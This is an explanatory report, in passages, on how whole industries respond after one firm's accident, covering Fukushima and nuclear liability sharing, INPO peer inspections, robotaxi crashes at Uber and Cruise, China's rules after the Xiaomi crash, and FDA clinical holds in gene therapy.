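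The Japanese government estimated that replacement fuel cost ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 fiscal year alone. It also set up a fund to help TEPCO compensate victims and required every nuclear operator to contribute. In the 2013 fiscal year, regular contributions totaled ¥163 billion, about two-thirds of it from companies other than TEPCO. Most of those companies were already losing money because their reactors were idle.

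Investors seem to have paid more attention to politics than to reactor design. Kawashima and Takeda (2012), in *The Effect of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Stock Prices of Electric Power Utilities in Japan*, found that utilities with nuclear plants lost more of their value than those without, but that owning the same type of reactor as Fukushima Daiichi made no apparent difference. This makes sense if investors expected the authorities to treat all reactors alike, as they largely did.

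Germany responded most strongly to the Fukushima accident. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had the country's oldest reactors shut down for three months. That summer, parliament permanently closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last three of which stopped in April 2023. Germany does not face tsunamis like the one that hit Fukushima, and its reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion to settle their claims over the phase-out.

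The NRC let American reactors keep running while their owners made changes. In March 2012 it ordered every plant to obtain portable equipment that could cool a reactor after a long power failure. It required stronger vents only at reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's. The industry estimated the total cost at roughly $4 billion.

Japan's shutdowns lasted longer than the American ones in 1979. American operators had a short list of changes to make, and the NRC could check when they had finished. Japan's new regulator did not bring its safety standards into force until July 2013, so for more than two years utilities could not know exactly what they had to do to restart. Ten years after the accident, most of the country's surviving reactors were still idle.

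### Sharing the bill by law

US law sets in advance how nuclear operators share the liability for an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, requires each plant to carry private insurance, which since 2024 has covered $500 million of claims. If the damage exceeds that amount, every operator owes a "retrospective premium" for each of its reactors, regardless of which company caused the accident.

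The NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the current maximum at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any year. The NRC must adjust both figures for inflation at least every five years. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Updates Price-Anderson Secondary Layer Protection* (2018) explains that a further 5% can be charged for administrative costs.

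With 94 reactors in the scheme, roughly the size of the US fleet, the total would be as follows.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance at the plant | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums (94 × $158.026 million) | $14,854 million |
| Additional 5% | $743 million |
| Total | $16,097 million |

A company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion, before the extra 5%, even if none of its reactors were involved in the accident. If it paid the maximum of about $247 million a year, it would finish paying in the seventh year.

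No accident has yet triggered these payments. The claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, which private insurance covered. In 1979 the maximum payment was $5 million per reactor, and Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988.

The Act gives operators mixed incentives. A careless operator owes the same premium per reactor as a careful one, so the owner of the reactor that failed would pay only about 1% of the shared layer. That weakens one reason to take precautions, although the owner would still lose its reactor and face an enormous clean-up. The owners of the other 93 reactors would pay the rest, which gives them a strong reason to care how their competitors run their plants, but the Act gives them no power to inspect those plants.

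### Inspecting one another

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979, after the presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Executives also feared for the industry's survival. Utility executives interviewed for the GAO's 1989 report still believed that one more serious incident could end any hope of a new generation of reactors.

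A well-run utility could lose its investment because of a badly run one across the country, so it had reason to help the other company improve, and to pressure it if it would not. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from this predicament.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each plant for roughly two weeks. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, test control-room crews on a simulator and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. An inspector who runs a similar plant knows where problems tend to go unnoticed, and takes good ideas back to that plant.

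INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and presents the result to the utility's chief executive. Rees writes that the ratings were also presented at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a poorly rated utility had to face colleagues who knew that its failures could make them lose their own plants. A bad rating also costs the utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own and which insures their plants against damage, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

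In Rees's account, these pressures worked because the industry was small and its managers came to share a professional culture in which running a plant badly was shameful. Much of that culture came from the nuclear navy. Responsible Care had a similar motive but began without inspections of this kind. Rees also thought INPO depended on the NRC, because a utility that ignored its peers risked having the regulator shut its plant.

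### INPO or the regulator?

American reactors became more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their potential output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. These figures measure reliability more than the chance of a meltdown, but frequent emergency shutdowns are a sign of trouble.

It is hard to give INPO the credit because the NRC tightened its rules, placed resident inspectors at plants and began publishing its own assessments in the same period. Every nuclear utility also joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way Barnett and King could for chemicals.

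Owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse, and may have improved, when plants moved from regulated utilities to companies selling power on the open market. Neither INPO nor the NRC had changed its approach for those plants alone, so incentives probably explain part of any improvement.

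The closest thing to a test is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years without getting the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* (1987) reported that on 31 March 1987 the NRC acted on a tip and ordered the plant to shut because control-room operators were sleeping on duty. Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989) reported that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties. After the shutdown order, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's president and chairman soon left. The plant stayed closed for two years.

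Peer pressure alone failed at Peach Bottom. INPO had noticed that the plant was badly run, but the plant kept operating until the regulator ordered it to shut down. A shutdown order does not replace a company's leadership, so INPO's assessment may still have mattered afterwards.

The regulator's record is also too weak to explain everything. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* examines three plants, Salem, Millstone and Cooper, whose safety problems went uncorrected for long periods under the NRC's supervision. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, found that some high-priority safety issues stayed open for nearly twenty years. INPO was inspecting plants throughout, so these failures count against it too. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only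 a thin lining to hold in the coolant. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had found the damage.

Rees argues that INPO worked because it had the regulator's power behind it. That explanation fits these cases better than the claim that either body made plants safe by itself. But it rests on interviews and case histories, so it is unclear how much INPO itself contributed.

Researchers cannot measure it well because INPO keeps its plant reports and ratings confidential. INPO argues that operators would be less frank if their admissions could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court backed this position in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. Critical Mass, a campaign group, had asked for reports that INPO voluntarily gave the NRC, and the court allowed the agency to withhold them.

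Because the ratings are secret, researchers cannot check whether poorly rated plants went on to have more accidents or near misses, or whether they improved after a bad rating or only after the NRC stepped in. People who live near a plant can read the NRC's inspection findings, but not the blunter opinion of the engineers who know such plants best. Chief executives and insurers can therefore tell a well-run plant from a badly run one far more easily than the public can, and a utility with an excellent rating cannot use it to reassure its neighbours after an accident elsewhere.

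## What did other self-driving car developers do after the Uber and Cruise crashes?

After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, a few other self-driving car developers stopped testing, but most carried on. Most had to decide for themselves, because the industry had nothing like INPO and many US states had no rules for testing self-driving cars. No rival is known to have paused after a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

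### Who stopped in March 2018

Uber halted its own road tests the day after the crash. The other companies responded as follows.

| Company | Response | Stated reason | What stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Paused by 20 March | Effect on its test drivers | Self-driving tests on US public roads | Back on US roads by October 2019 |
| nuTonomy and Optimus Ride | Paused by 21 March | Boston's request | Tests on Boston's public roads | After about a week |
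| Nvidia | Paused within a day or two, announced 27 March | To learn from the crash | Five self-driving test cars on public roads | No date announced with the pause |
| Ford and General Motors | Carried on | – | Nothing | – |
| BMW | Carried on | – | Nothing | – |

Accounts differ on whether Toyota also stopped testing in Japan. AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018) reported that Toyota had paused all its public road tests, in Japan as well as in California and Michigan. Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars* reported that tests on Japanese roads would continue. The second account is probably right, because the statement AFP quoted came from Toyota's US research company and covered only that company's tests. Toyota's spokesman also mentioned only Michigan and California to The Japan Times.

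Toyota said the pause would give its drivers time "to settle their feelings and come to a sense of balance". Its North American chief executive, Jim Lentz, later said doubts about the technology had not prompted the decision (Cowan, 2018, *Toyota's Plano-based CEO talks self-driving cars*). On this account, Toyota had no technical fault to fix, so it had no obvious test to pass before restarting.

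It is unclear exactly when Toyota returned to public roads or whether it changed anything first. Hawkins reported in *Toyota will test self-driving car 'edge cases' at new proving ground* that in May 2018 the company announced a 60-acre closed site in Michigan for scenarios too dangerous to test in traffic. The crash is unlikely to have prompted the project, which probably took longer to plan than the six weeks between the crash and the announcement. An October 2019 announcement by Toyota mentions tests on public roads around its offices in Ann Arbor and Los Altos. By 2022 the company was assessing both its vehicles and its safety drivers on closed courses to prepare for road tests (Toyota, 2022), but that practice may be older than the pause.

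Nvidia, which sold chips to Uber, said it was suspending its tests "to learn from the Uber incident", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia suspends self-driving car tests*. But it kept collecting data with human-driven cars and testing on private tracks and in simulation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that good engineers stop whenever an incident offers something new to learn. "There's no question that everyone in the industry should pause," he said, according to The Verge's *Nvidia further distances itself from Uber in wake of fatal self-driving crash*.

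Nvidia's shares closed 7.8% lower on the day news broke that it had paused its self-driving tests, cutting its value by more than $11 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018). The pause cannot account for the whole loss, because technology shares fell generally that day and the Nasdaq index lost about 2.9%. But The Verge reported that investors had connected the pause with the technology in Uber's cars. The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that Uber bought only Nvidia's standard graphics chips and did not use its self-driving platform, Drive. A company that was not involved in a crash can evidently hurt its own share price by pausing tests, if investors take the pause as a sign that it shares the fault.

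Boston ended its pause after reviewing both companies' safety procedures. Officials also re-examined where the cars could drive, according to Boston 25 News' *Self-driving cars back on the streets in Boston's Seaport*. CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston* described the safety measures as "still in place" when testing resumed, which suggests that the city added no new ones. Three months later, the city let nuTonomy test on roads across Boston, WBUR (2018) reported. Smart Cities Dive reported that a trained driver would be at the wheel and a second person would monitor the car's systems.

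Some companies that carried on went beyond their existing plans. In the week of Nvidia's announcement, Waymo, Google's sister company, said it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars and open a commercial service in Phoenix, the metropolitan area where Herzberg had died, according to Edelstein's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*. Mobileye, a competitor owned by Intel, publicly criticised Uber's system. Hyundai did not announce a pause, but according to Eisenstein's *Toyota Will "Pause" Testing of Autonomous Vehicles On Public Roads* (2018), one of its directors said the crash had made the company more cautious about mass-producing self-driving cars.

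Toyota and Nvidia are therefore the only other developers known to have stopped testing by choice, though 62 companies had permits to test in California alone by January 2019. Others may have stopped without announcing it, as Nvidia didn't disclose its own pause for a week.

### What went wrong in Tempe

The NTSB adopted its final report in November 2019, twenty months after the Uber crash. It found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works well.

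Data from the car show how the software failed.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software identified an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second |
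| 0.2 | The car began to slow gently and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Uber also had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators encountered jaywalkers often enough that their training covered jaywalking.

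Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just reduce the speed of impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other.

This design depended on an alert operator. But a few months earlier Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the video of the operators. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid hitting her.

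### Who could have had the same flaw?

None of the companies that paused is known to have used Uber's driving software. Nvidia's chips were in the car, but the NTSB's account of the cause does not involve them, and the car recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip. Still, every developer has to balance false alarms against missed hazards, and one that independently set the balance as Uber did would have had a similar weakness.

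Operator inattention was a more widely shared risk. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people monitor automated systems very poorly, and get worse at it as the systems become more reliable. Any company that relied on a safety driver faced this problem, including Ford, General Motors and BMW, which kept testing. A second person in the car reduces the danger, and General Motors' Cruise used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Companies that tested with one unmonitored operator were the most exposed, whether or not they paused.

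Toyota's explanation was closer to the eventual finding than Nvidia's because it concerned the drivers. But Toyota was worried about their distress, and drivers who have had time to recover from bad news can still start looking at their phones.

Boston's review also touched on the right subjects, although it finished long before investigators had established the cause of the Uber crash. The city required emergency braking on every car and a competent driver, and Uber's test would have been safer with both. CleanTechnica's *NuTonomy Restarts Self-Driving Vehicle Testing In Boston Following Pause* (2018) nonetheless dismissed the city's request as partly "a PR exercise". However, requiring a driver does not ensure that the driver is watching, and Uber's operator had passed the company's training.

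Another developer that wanted to compare its own cars with Uber's would have had to wait for the NTSB's preliminary report, which came out on 24 May 2018 and disclosed that Uber had disabled emergency braking. By then nuTonomy had been back on the road for about two months.

Uber itself resumed road tests on 20 December 2018 with two operators in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and made the software keep its record of an object's movements. It also limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. A thorough check at another developer would probably have covered similar issues.

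### Trust, rules and mileage

The public became more afraid of self-driving cars in general after the Uber crash. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the share of US drivers who told the motoring organisation AAA they would be too afraid to ride in one had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. In April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, it rose to 73%. A year later it was still 71%, according to *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

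The crash may not explain all of that increase. Five days later, a Tesla using its driver-assistance system crashed in California and killed its driver, and the survey could not separate the effects of the two crashes. The December figure is also well below the other three, so it may have been unusually favourable. But the ten-point rise is consistent with damage to the whole industry's reputation, since AAA asked about the technology and not about Uber.

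State governments responded very differently. Arizona's governor suspended only Uber, although Waymo, Intel and Cruise also tested around Phoenix, according to Korosec (2018) in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*. When the NTSB finished its investigation, another company could still legally test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

The Uber crash changed what Pennsylvania asked of every developer. State officials told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's testing methods had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. In it, the state asked developers to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. For testing at more than 25 mph, it asked for either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a single operator. Compliance was voluntary, but all six developers in the state applied for permits,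 and the state asked each for more information before approving it. All six used two operators.

The federal government did less, and did not impose the national moratorium on road tests that Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, called for. The NTSB urged NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require safety reports from every developer and to evaluate them. By November 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily.

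Self-driving tests in California grew despite the Uber crash. Developers reported about 500,000 miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for the year to November 2017, about 2 million for the following year and about 2.9 million for the year after that. When Uber regained permission to test there in early 2020, 65 other companies held permits, according to Silicon UK's *Uber To Relaunch Self-Driving Vehicle Tests In California*. Testing might have grown faster without the crash, but the pauses were too few and too small to show in the totals.

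### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video showing that a human driver had hit her first, according to written answers to the US Senate published by Newly Possible. But its crash report left out the dragging, as Aleksandar Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, a summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw at a meeting the next day also stopped before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later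 concluded that its employees had tried to show all of it, but that a poor internet connection may have kept regulators from seeing the dragging, and that nobody had mentioned it aloud.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. A year later Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

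Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout. In March 2024 California allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and to the suburbs south of San Francisco. Waymo may still have lost some goodwill. The *Robotaxi Open Letter*, from a drivers' union, cites the Cruise dragging and false report alongside recalls by Waymo and Tesla to argue for keeping humans in vehicles. A California law passed in 2024 also lets police, starting in July 2026, issue notices to operators whose driverless cars break traffic rules. The law applies to every operator, and complaints about both Waymo's and Cruise's cars contributed to it.

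### Why nobody followed Cruise

In 2023, outsiders could blame Cruise specifically because it had misled its regulator. Rivals could condemn that without raising doubts about their own cars, and Han, Pollock and Paruchuri would expect them to do well in that situation. Uber's crash in March 2018 was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian, and nobody outside the investigation knew then why the car had failed to stop.

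Waymo also had much more to lose by pausing in 2023 than Nvidia and Toyota had in 2018. Nvidia took five cars off public roads that year, and Toyota kept its test fleet small. Neither company lost fares, because neither was selling rides. Waymo had paying passengers who might have switched to another service, and a halt might have suggested that its cars had the same problem as Cruise's. It also stood to gain customers by continuing to operate.

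The difference in blame had little to do with how many developers might have the same technical fault. Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still because its software had misinterpreted a collision. Any driverless car has to decide whether to stop or pull over after hitting something, so how it makes that decision mattered to every operator. Cruise's dishonesty may have drawn attention away from this issue. Waymo did not publicly pause, but it may have checked its own software without announcing it.

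### China's rules after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in eastern China, killing three university students. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on. The system warned of an obstacle ahead, and the driver took over only seconds before the impact.

On 16 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met representatives of nearly 60 companies. It told car makers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" to advertise systems that need a human to pay attention. It also restricted remote software updates to these systems in customers' cars, and told companies to stop testing unfinished versions on ordinary drivers. The restrictions covered the whole industry, including companies whose software had nothing in common with Xiaomi's.

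Regulators had started tightening the rules before the crash. At the end of February, the ministry and China's market regulator had issued a notice about software updates and misleading claims, and officials presented the April meeting as a step towards carrying it out. The crash probably made enforcement faster and stricter.

The shared problem was what drivers believed their cars could do. If several companies advertise driver assistance as though it could drive the car alone, customers of any of them may not be attentive enough, however different the software is. An advertising rule addresses that problem directly, so applying it to every company made more sense than recalling every company's cars would have.

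CoMotion's *Autonomous imperfections* (April 2026) described more recent failures in China, where passengers were trapped for hours in robotaxis that had stopped moving. It also noted that leading American operators had declined to provide data on how often their cars needed human help. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether an American fleet could strand its passengers in the same way.

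### Should one crash change every fleet?

Bauranov argues that one operator's accident leads to changes for all operators in commercial aviation, but not under robotaxi regulation. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators spent two years finding the wreck. They established that ice had disrupted the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected and the pilots had mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions, and regulators required airline pilots around the world to train for stalls at high altitude.

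Eight months after the Cruise incident, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier that hooked onto the car. As it tried to pull over, the car pushed the barrier along and scraped five parked vehicles. According to Bauranov, reports to NHTSA in the two years after the Cruise incident show that robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

NHTSA can order a recall when vehicles share a defective design, which works well for problems like a faulty ignition switch. Recalls are less suited to a dangerous behaviour that several companies' separately written software might produce. Bauranov therefore wants Congress to let the agency issue directives to all operators at once. The agency would describe the unsafe behaviour and set a deadline for each operator to test its fleet, fix any problem and demonstrate the result. Bauranov also wants operators to report near misses and sensor failures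 as well as crashes, and proposes a confidential reporting system like the one NASA has run for pilots since 1976.

Bauranov models the proposal on the airworthiness directives issued by the US aviation regulator, but each of those normally covers a particular type of aircraft, engine or part. Only airlines that fly the A330 have to act on an A330 directive, because those planes share a design. Robotaxi developers mostly build their own systems, so a fault in one is much weaker evidence of a fault in another. Stall training is a better precedent, because a pilot of any airliner can make the same mistake.

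Rules that cover several operators are also less useful for now because Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, by Bauranov's figures, so many of the repeated failures are likely to be its own. For example, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. The remedy is to make Waymo fix its cars, which doesn't require a directive to anyone else. The argument for shared rules will get stronger if Tesla, Zoox and others gain market share.

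Death rates do not yet show whether self-driving cars save lives, so they cannot settle the possible objection that stricter rules would delay a life-saving technology. Bauranov reports two deaths in Waymo's first 200 million miles, or 1.0 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 on US roads as a whole. With only two deaths, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6. Waymo also drives mostly in cities, so the national average is not an ideal comparison. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates would give a more precise answer.

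Differences between designs are less of a problem for Bauranov's proposal than they might seem, because the directives would concern a car's behavior rather than its software. After the Cruise incident, for example, NHTSA could have asked every operator to show what its cars do when they hit something and then cannot locate it. Operators could have tested this in simulation and with dummies on a closed track while their cars continued to carry passengers. But NHTSA would need staff to write the directives and judge the answers, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

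## Why do gene therapy trials at different companies stop together?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a power over gene therapy like the one Bauranov wants for robotaxis. When a patient dies in one company's trial, it can stop other companies' trials that share the suspected cause. It did so after a teenager died in 1999 and after two children in France developed leukaemia in 2002. In 2025, after three of Sarepta Therapeutics' patients died, it stopped only Sarepta's trials. Companies and investors have been less selective, and some firms that had little in common with the affected company beyond working on gene therapy have also cut back their research.

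### The same virus in different treatments

Gene therapy puts genetic material into a patient's cells, often to replace a faulty gene. The carrier that takes it there is called a vector. As Patterson (2000) explained to the US Senate, most vectors are disabled viruses, which enter cells much as ordinary viruses do. Developers draw on a fairly small set of them:

- Adenovirus, a relative of some common cold viruses, can provoke a strong immune reaction.
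- Retroviruses insert their cargo into the cell's own DNA.
- Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is not known to cause disease, and mostly leaves its cargo outside the cell's DNA.

Two companies can treat unrelated diseases with almost the same virus. *Gene Therapy Patient Tracking System*, an FDA document, gives this as a reason to compare safety data across products from different developers.

The cause of a death determines which other products come under suspicion. If the patient's immune system reacted to the virus's outer shell, or capsid, any treatment that uses a similar shell may be dangerous. If the inserted gene caused the harm, only treatments with that gene are suspect. Dose also matters. According to Huxiu's *又一例基因治疗患儿死亡背后* (2026), a pooled analysis found serious adverse events in every muscle-disease trial that used more than 100 trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight.

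Gene therapy trials are small, so a company can rarely show that its product is safe by pointing to healthy patients. Suppose a vector kills one patient in 100. A company that has treated ten people has a 90% chance of having seen no deaths. Even if all ten are well, its data can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a risk of death as high as 26%. The company may learn more from a death at another company that uses the same vector than from its own results.

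### How a clinical hold works

A clinical hold is an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. In the United States, only the FDA can issue one, according to *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (National Institutes of Health, NIH, 2000). NIH, which funds much of the research, can warn and advise.

A company must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death associated with its product. The FDA can then impose a hold if participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". It does not have to prove that the product caused the death, and it can also impose a hold if it has too little information to judge the risk.

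During a hold, the company can't treat new patients. A partial hold stops only part of the work, such as the highest dose or one age group. In an ordinary drug trial, patients already enrolled usually stop taking the drug too, but gene therapy is typically a single treatment that doctors can't undo. A hold therefore protects people still waiting for treatment, while those already treated need monitoring.

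The FDA explains its reasons in writing within 30 days of stopping a trial. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to reply, and the trial can't restart without its permission. The FDA's requests depend on the suspected cause. A company might repeat an animal study, lower the dose, exclude the patients at greatest risk or add blood tests that would catch the problem early.

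The FDA sees every company's trial plans, so it can search for trials that share the suspect feature. Rivals can't do this themselves because the law requires the agency to keep those plans confidential. In 2018, Toyota and nuTonomy had no comparable body to tell them whether their cars had the same fault as Uber's.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a liver disorder that he largely controlled with diet and medication. In September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused an adenovirus carrying a corrective gene into the artery leading to his liver. He died four days later. After ten years of trials, NIH presumed his death to be the first that gene therapy had directly caused.

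The FDA immediately put Gelsinger's trial on hold. It then looked for other trials that put adenovirus into patients' blood vessels, told the companies and researchers running them about his death, and asked whether their patients had shown similar liver or clotting problems. In October it also put on hold two cancer trials that injected high doses of adenovirus into the liver. The drug company Schering-Plough disclosed that three liver cancer patients treated the same way as Gelsinger had suffered serious side effects, IATP reported.

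Most other adenovirus trials carried on. Adenovirus was the vector in about a quarter of the 372 trials registered with NIH. An expert group reviewed more than 70 of them, with over 1,200 participants, and advised researchers to continue with greater caution, according to Patterson. Trials that shared only the vector faced questions, and those put on hold also shared a high dose and the target organ. Researchers who used other vectors received a notice of the death.

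The review also showed that other researchers could have learned little from earlier trials. NIH required researchers to report every serious adverse event immediately. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* reports that they sent in 691 reports after Gelsinger's death, but had submitted only 39 of these, fewer than 6%, on time. NIH had never seen the other 652. California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS* reports that NIH later raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970.

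Researchers had to report any death or serious illness during a trial, whatever the cause, and many participants had advanced cancer, so these figures do not mean that gene therapy had harmed hundreds of people. NIH said it had "found nothing to indicate these deaths were related to gene therapy", according to California Healthline.

Raub (2000) told the Senate that the FDA had received its own reports on time. But the FDA generally couldn't publish these warnings. NIH could have published them, but it didn't have them.

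Some of the failings were specific to the University of Pennsylvania. In January 2000 the FDA suspended all human research at the university's gene therapy institute, according to Distillations. The FDA (2002) alleged in a letter to the institute's head, James Wilson, that he had "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations". The university paid a $514,000 settlement, and in 2005 Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his research. The FDA treated these failings separately from the danger of the vector, so they did not stop trials elsewhere.

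### Leukaemia in the French trial

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID) are born without a working immune system, and most die in infancy if untreated. Doctors at the Necker hospital in Paris removed blood stem cells from some of these boys, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene and returned the cells. In 2000 they reported the first clear cures by gene therapy.

In 2002 one of the boys developed a leukaemia-like disease. Science (2003) reported that the FDA learned of a second case on 20 December. Researchers found that in both boys the retrovirus had inserted itself near a gene that can drive cells to multiply. Blood stem cells survive for years and produce vast numbers of descendants, so one badly placed insertion can eventually cause cancer. Any treatment that put a retrovirus into blood stem cells might carry the same risk, whatever disease it was meant to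 treat.

After the first case, the FDA put three US trials for immune deficiencies on hold. On 14 January 2003 it paused 27 more, covering every active US trial that used a retrovirus to put genes into blood stem cells.

| US gene therapy trials in January 2003 | Approximate number | FDA's action |
|---|---|---|
| Retrovirus, blood stem cells | 30 | Held |
| Retrovirus, other cells | 30 | None |
| Other vectors | 140 | None |

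The 27 trials involved several hundred patients. FDA official Philip Noguchi said the agency saw "no evidence" that the patients were actually at risk, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. But the French boys had fallen ill about two and a half to three years after treatment, and many American patients had not yet had time to develop the disease.

Germany acted more broadly than the FDA after the first case. Experts meeting in September 2002 agreed not to treat new patients with retrovirally modified cells, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), the German regulator. The institute told German researchers about the second case within a day (*Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France*, 2003). By February 2003, Germany's gene therapy commission was recommending that some retroviral trials start or continue (Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, *Commission of Somatic Gene Therapy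 decides Continuation*, 2003). Britain's advisory committee declined to halt the country's X-SCID trial, the Progress Educational Trust reported, although the committee restricted new treatment.

In the United States, NIH's advisers recommended in February 2003 that doctors offer the X-SCID treatment only to children who had no suitable bone marrow donor or whose transplant had failed. The FDA reviewed the other trials individually and began letting them resume that spring. Researchers generally had to warn patients about leukaemia and monitor their blood for a single modified cell line that was starting to dominate. When a third French boy fell ill in early 2005, the FDA put only three trials on hold.

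Later cases supported the FDA's caution. Five of the 20 boys treated in the Paris and London trials developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

### Companies that shared only the name

In January 2003, the FDA stopped about 30 of the 200 US trials, but research declined well beyond those trials. Kapoor and Klueter (2020), in *Progress and setbacks*, used patent applications to estimate how much effort companies and public institutes put into gene therapy. They found that applications in 2003–2005 were 11% below their level in the previous five years. Their estimates imply the following changes for different kinds of organisation.

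| Organisation | Change in gene therapy patenting |
|---|---|
| Public research institutes | +15% |
| Established drug companies | −23% |
| Biotech companies | −29% |
| Firms listed on a stock market | −30% |
| Privately financed firms | −6% (not statistically significant) |

Merck and Pfizer shrank or sold their gene therapy units. Kapoor and Klueter also name Introgen and Vical among the biotech companies that cut back or left the field. Introgen used adenovirus and Vical delivered DNA without a virus, so neither company's treatments risked causing leukaemia through a retrovirus. But Introgen's medical chief, James Merritt, described "genuine surprise and horror" in the industry at the news from France, according to BioWorld.

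Pressure from investors probably explains much of the difference between listed and private firms. Patenting also fell by about a quarter in countries where investors could move money easily, but not elsewhere. The increase at public institutes suggests that public funding held up better than Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* describes. The article says that both public and private funding dried up after Gelsinger's death.

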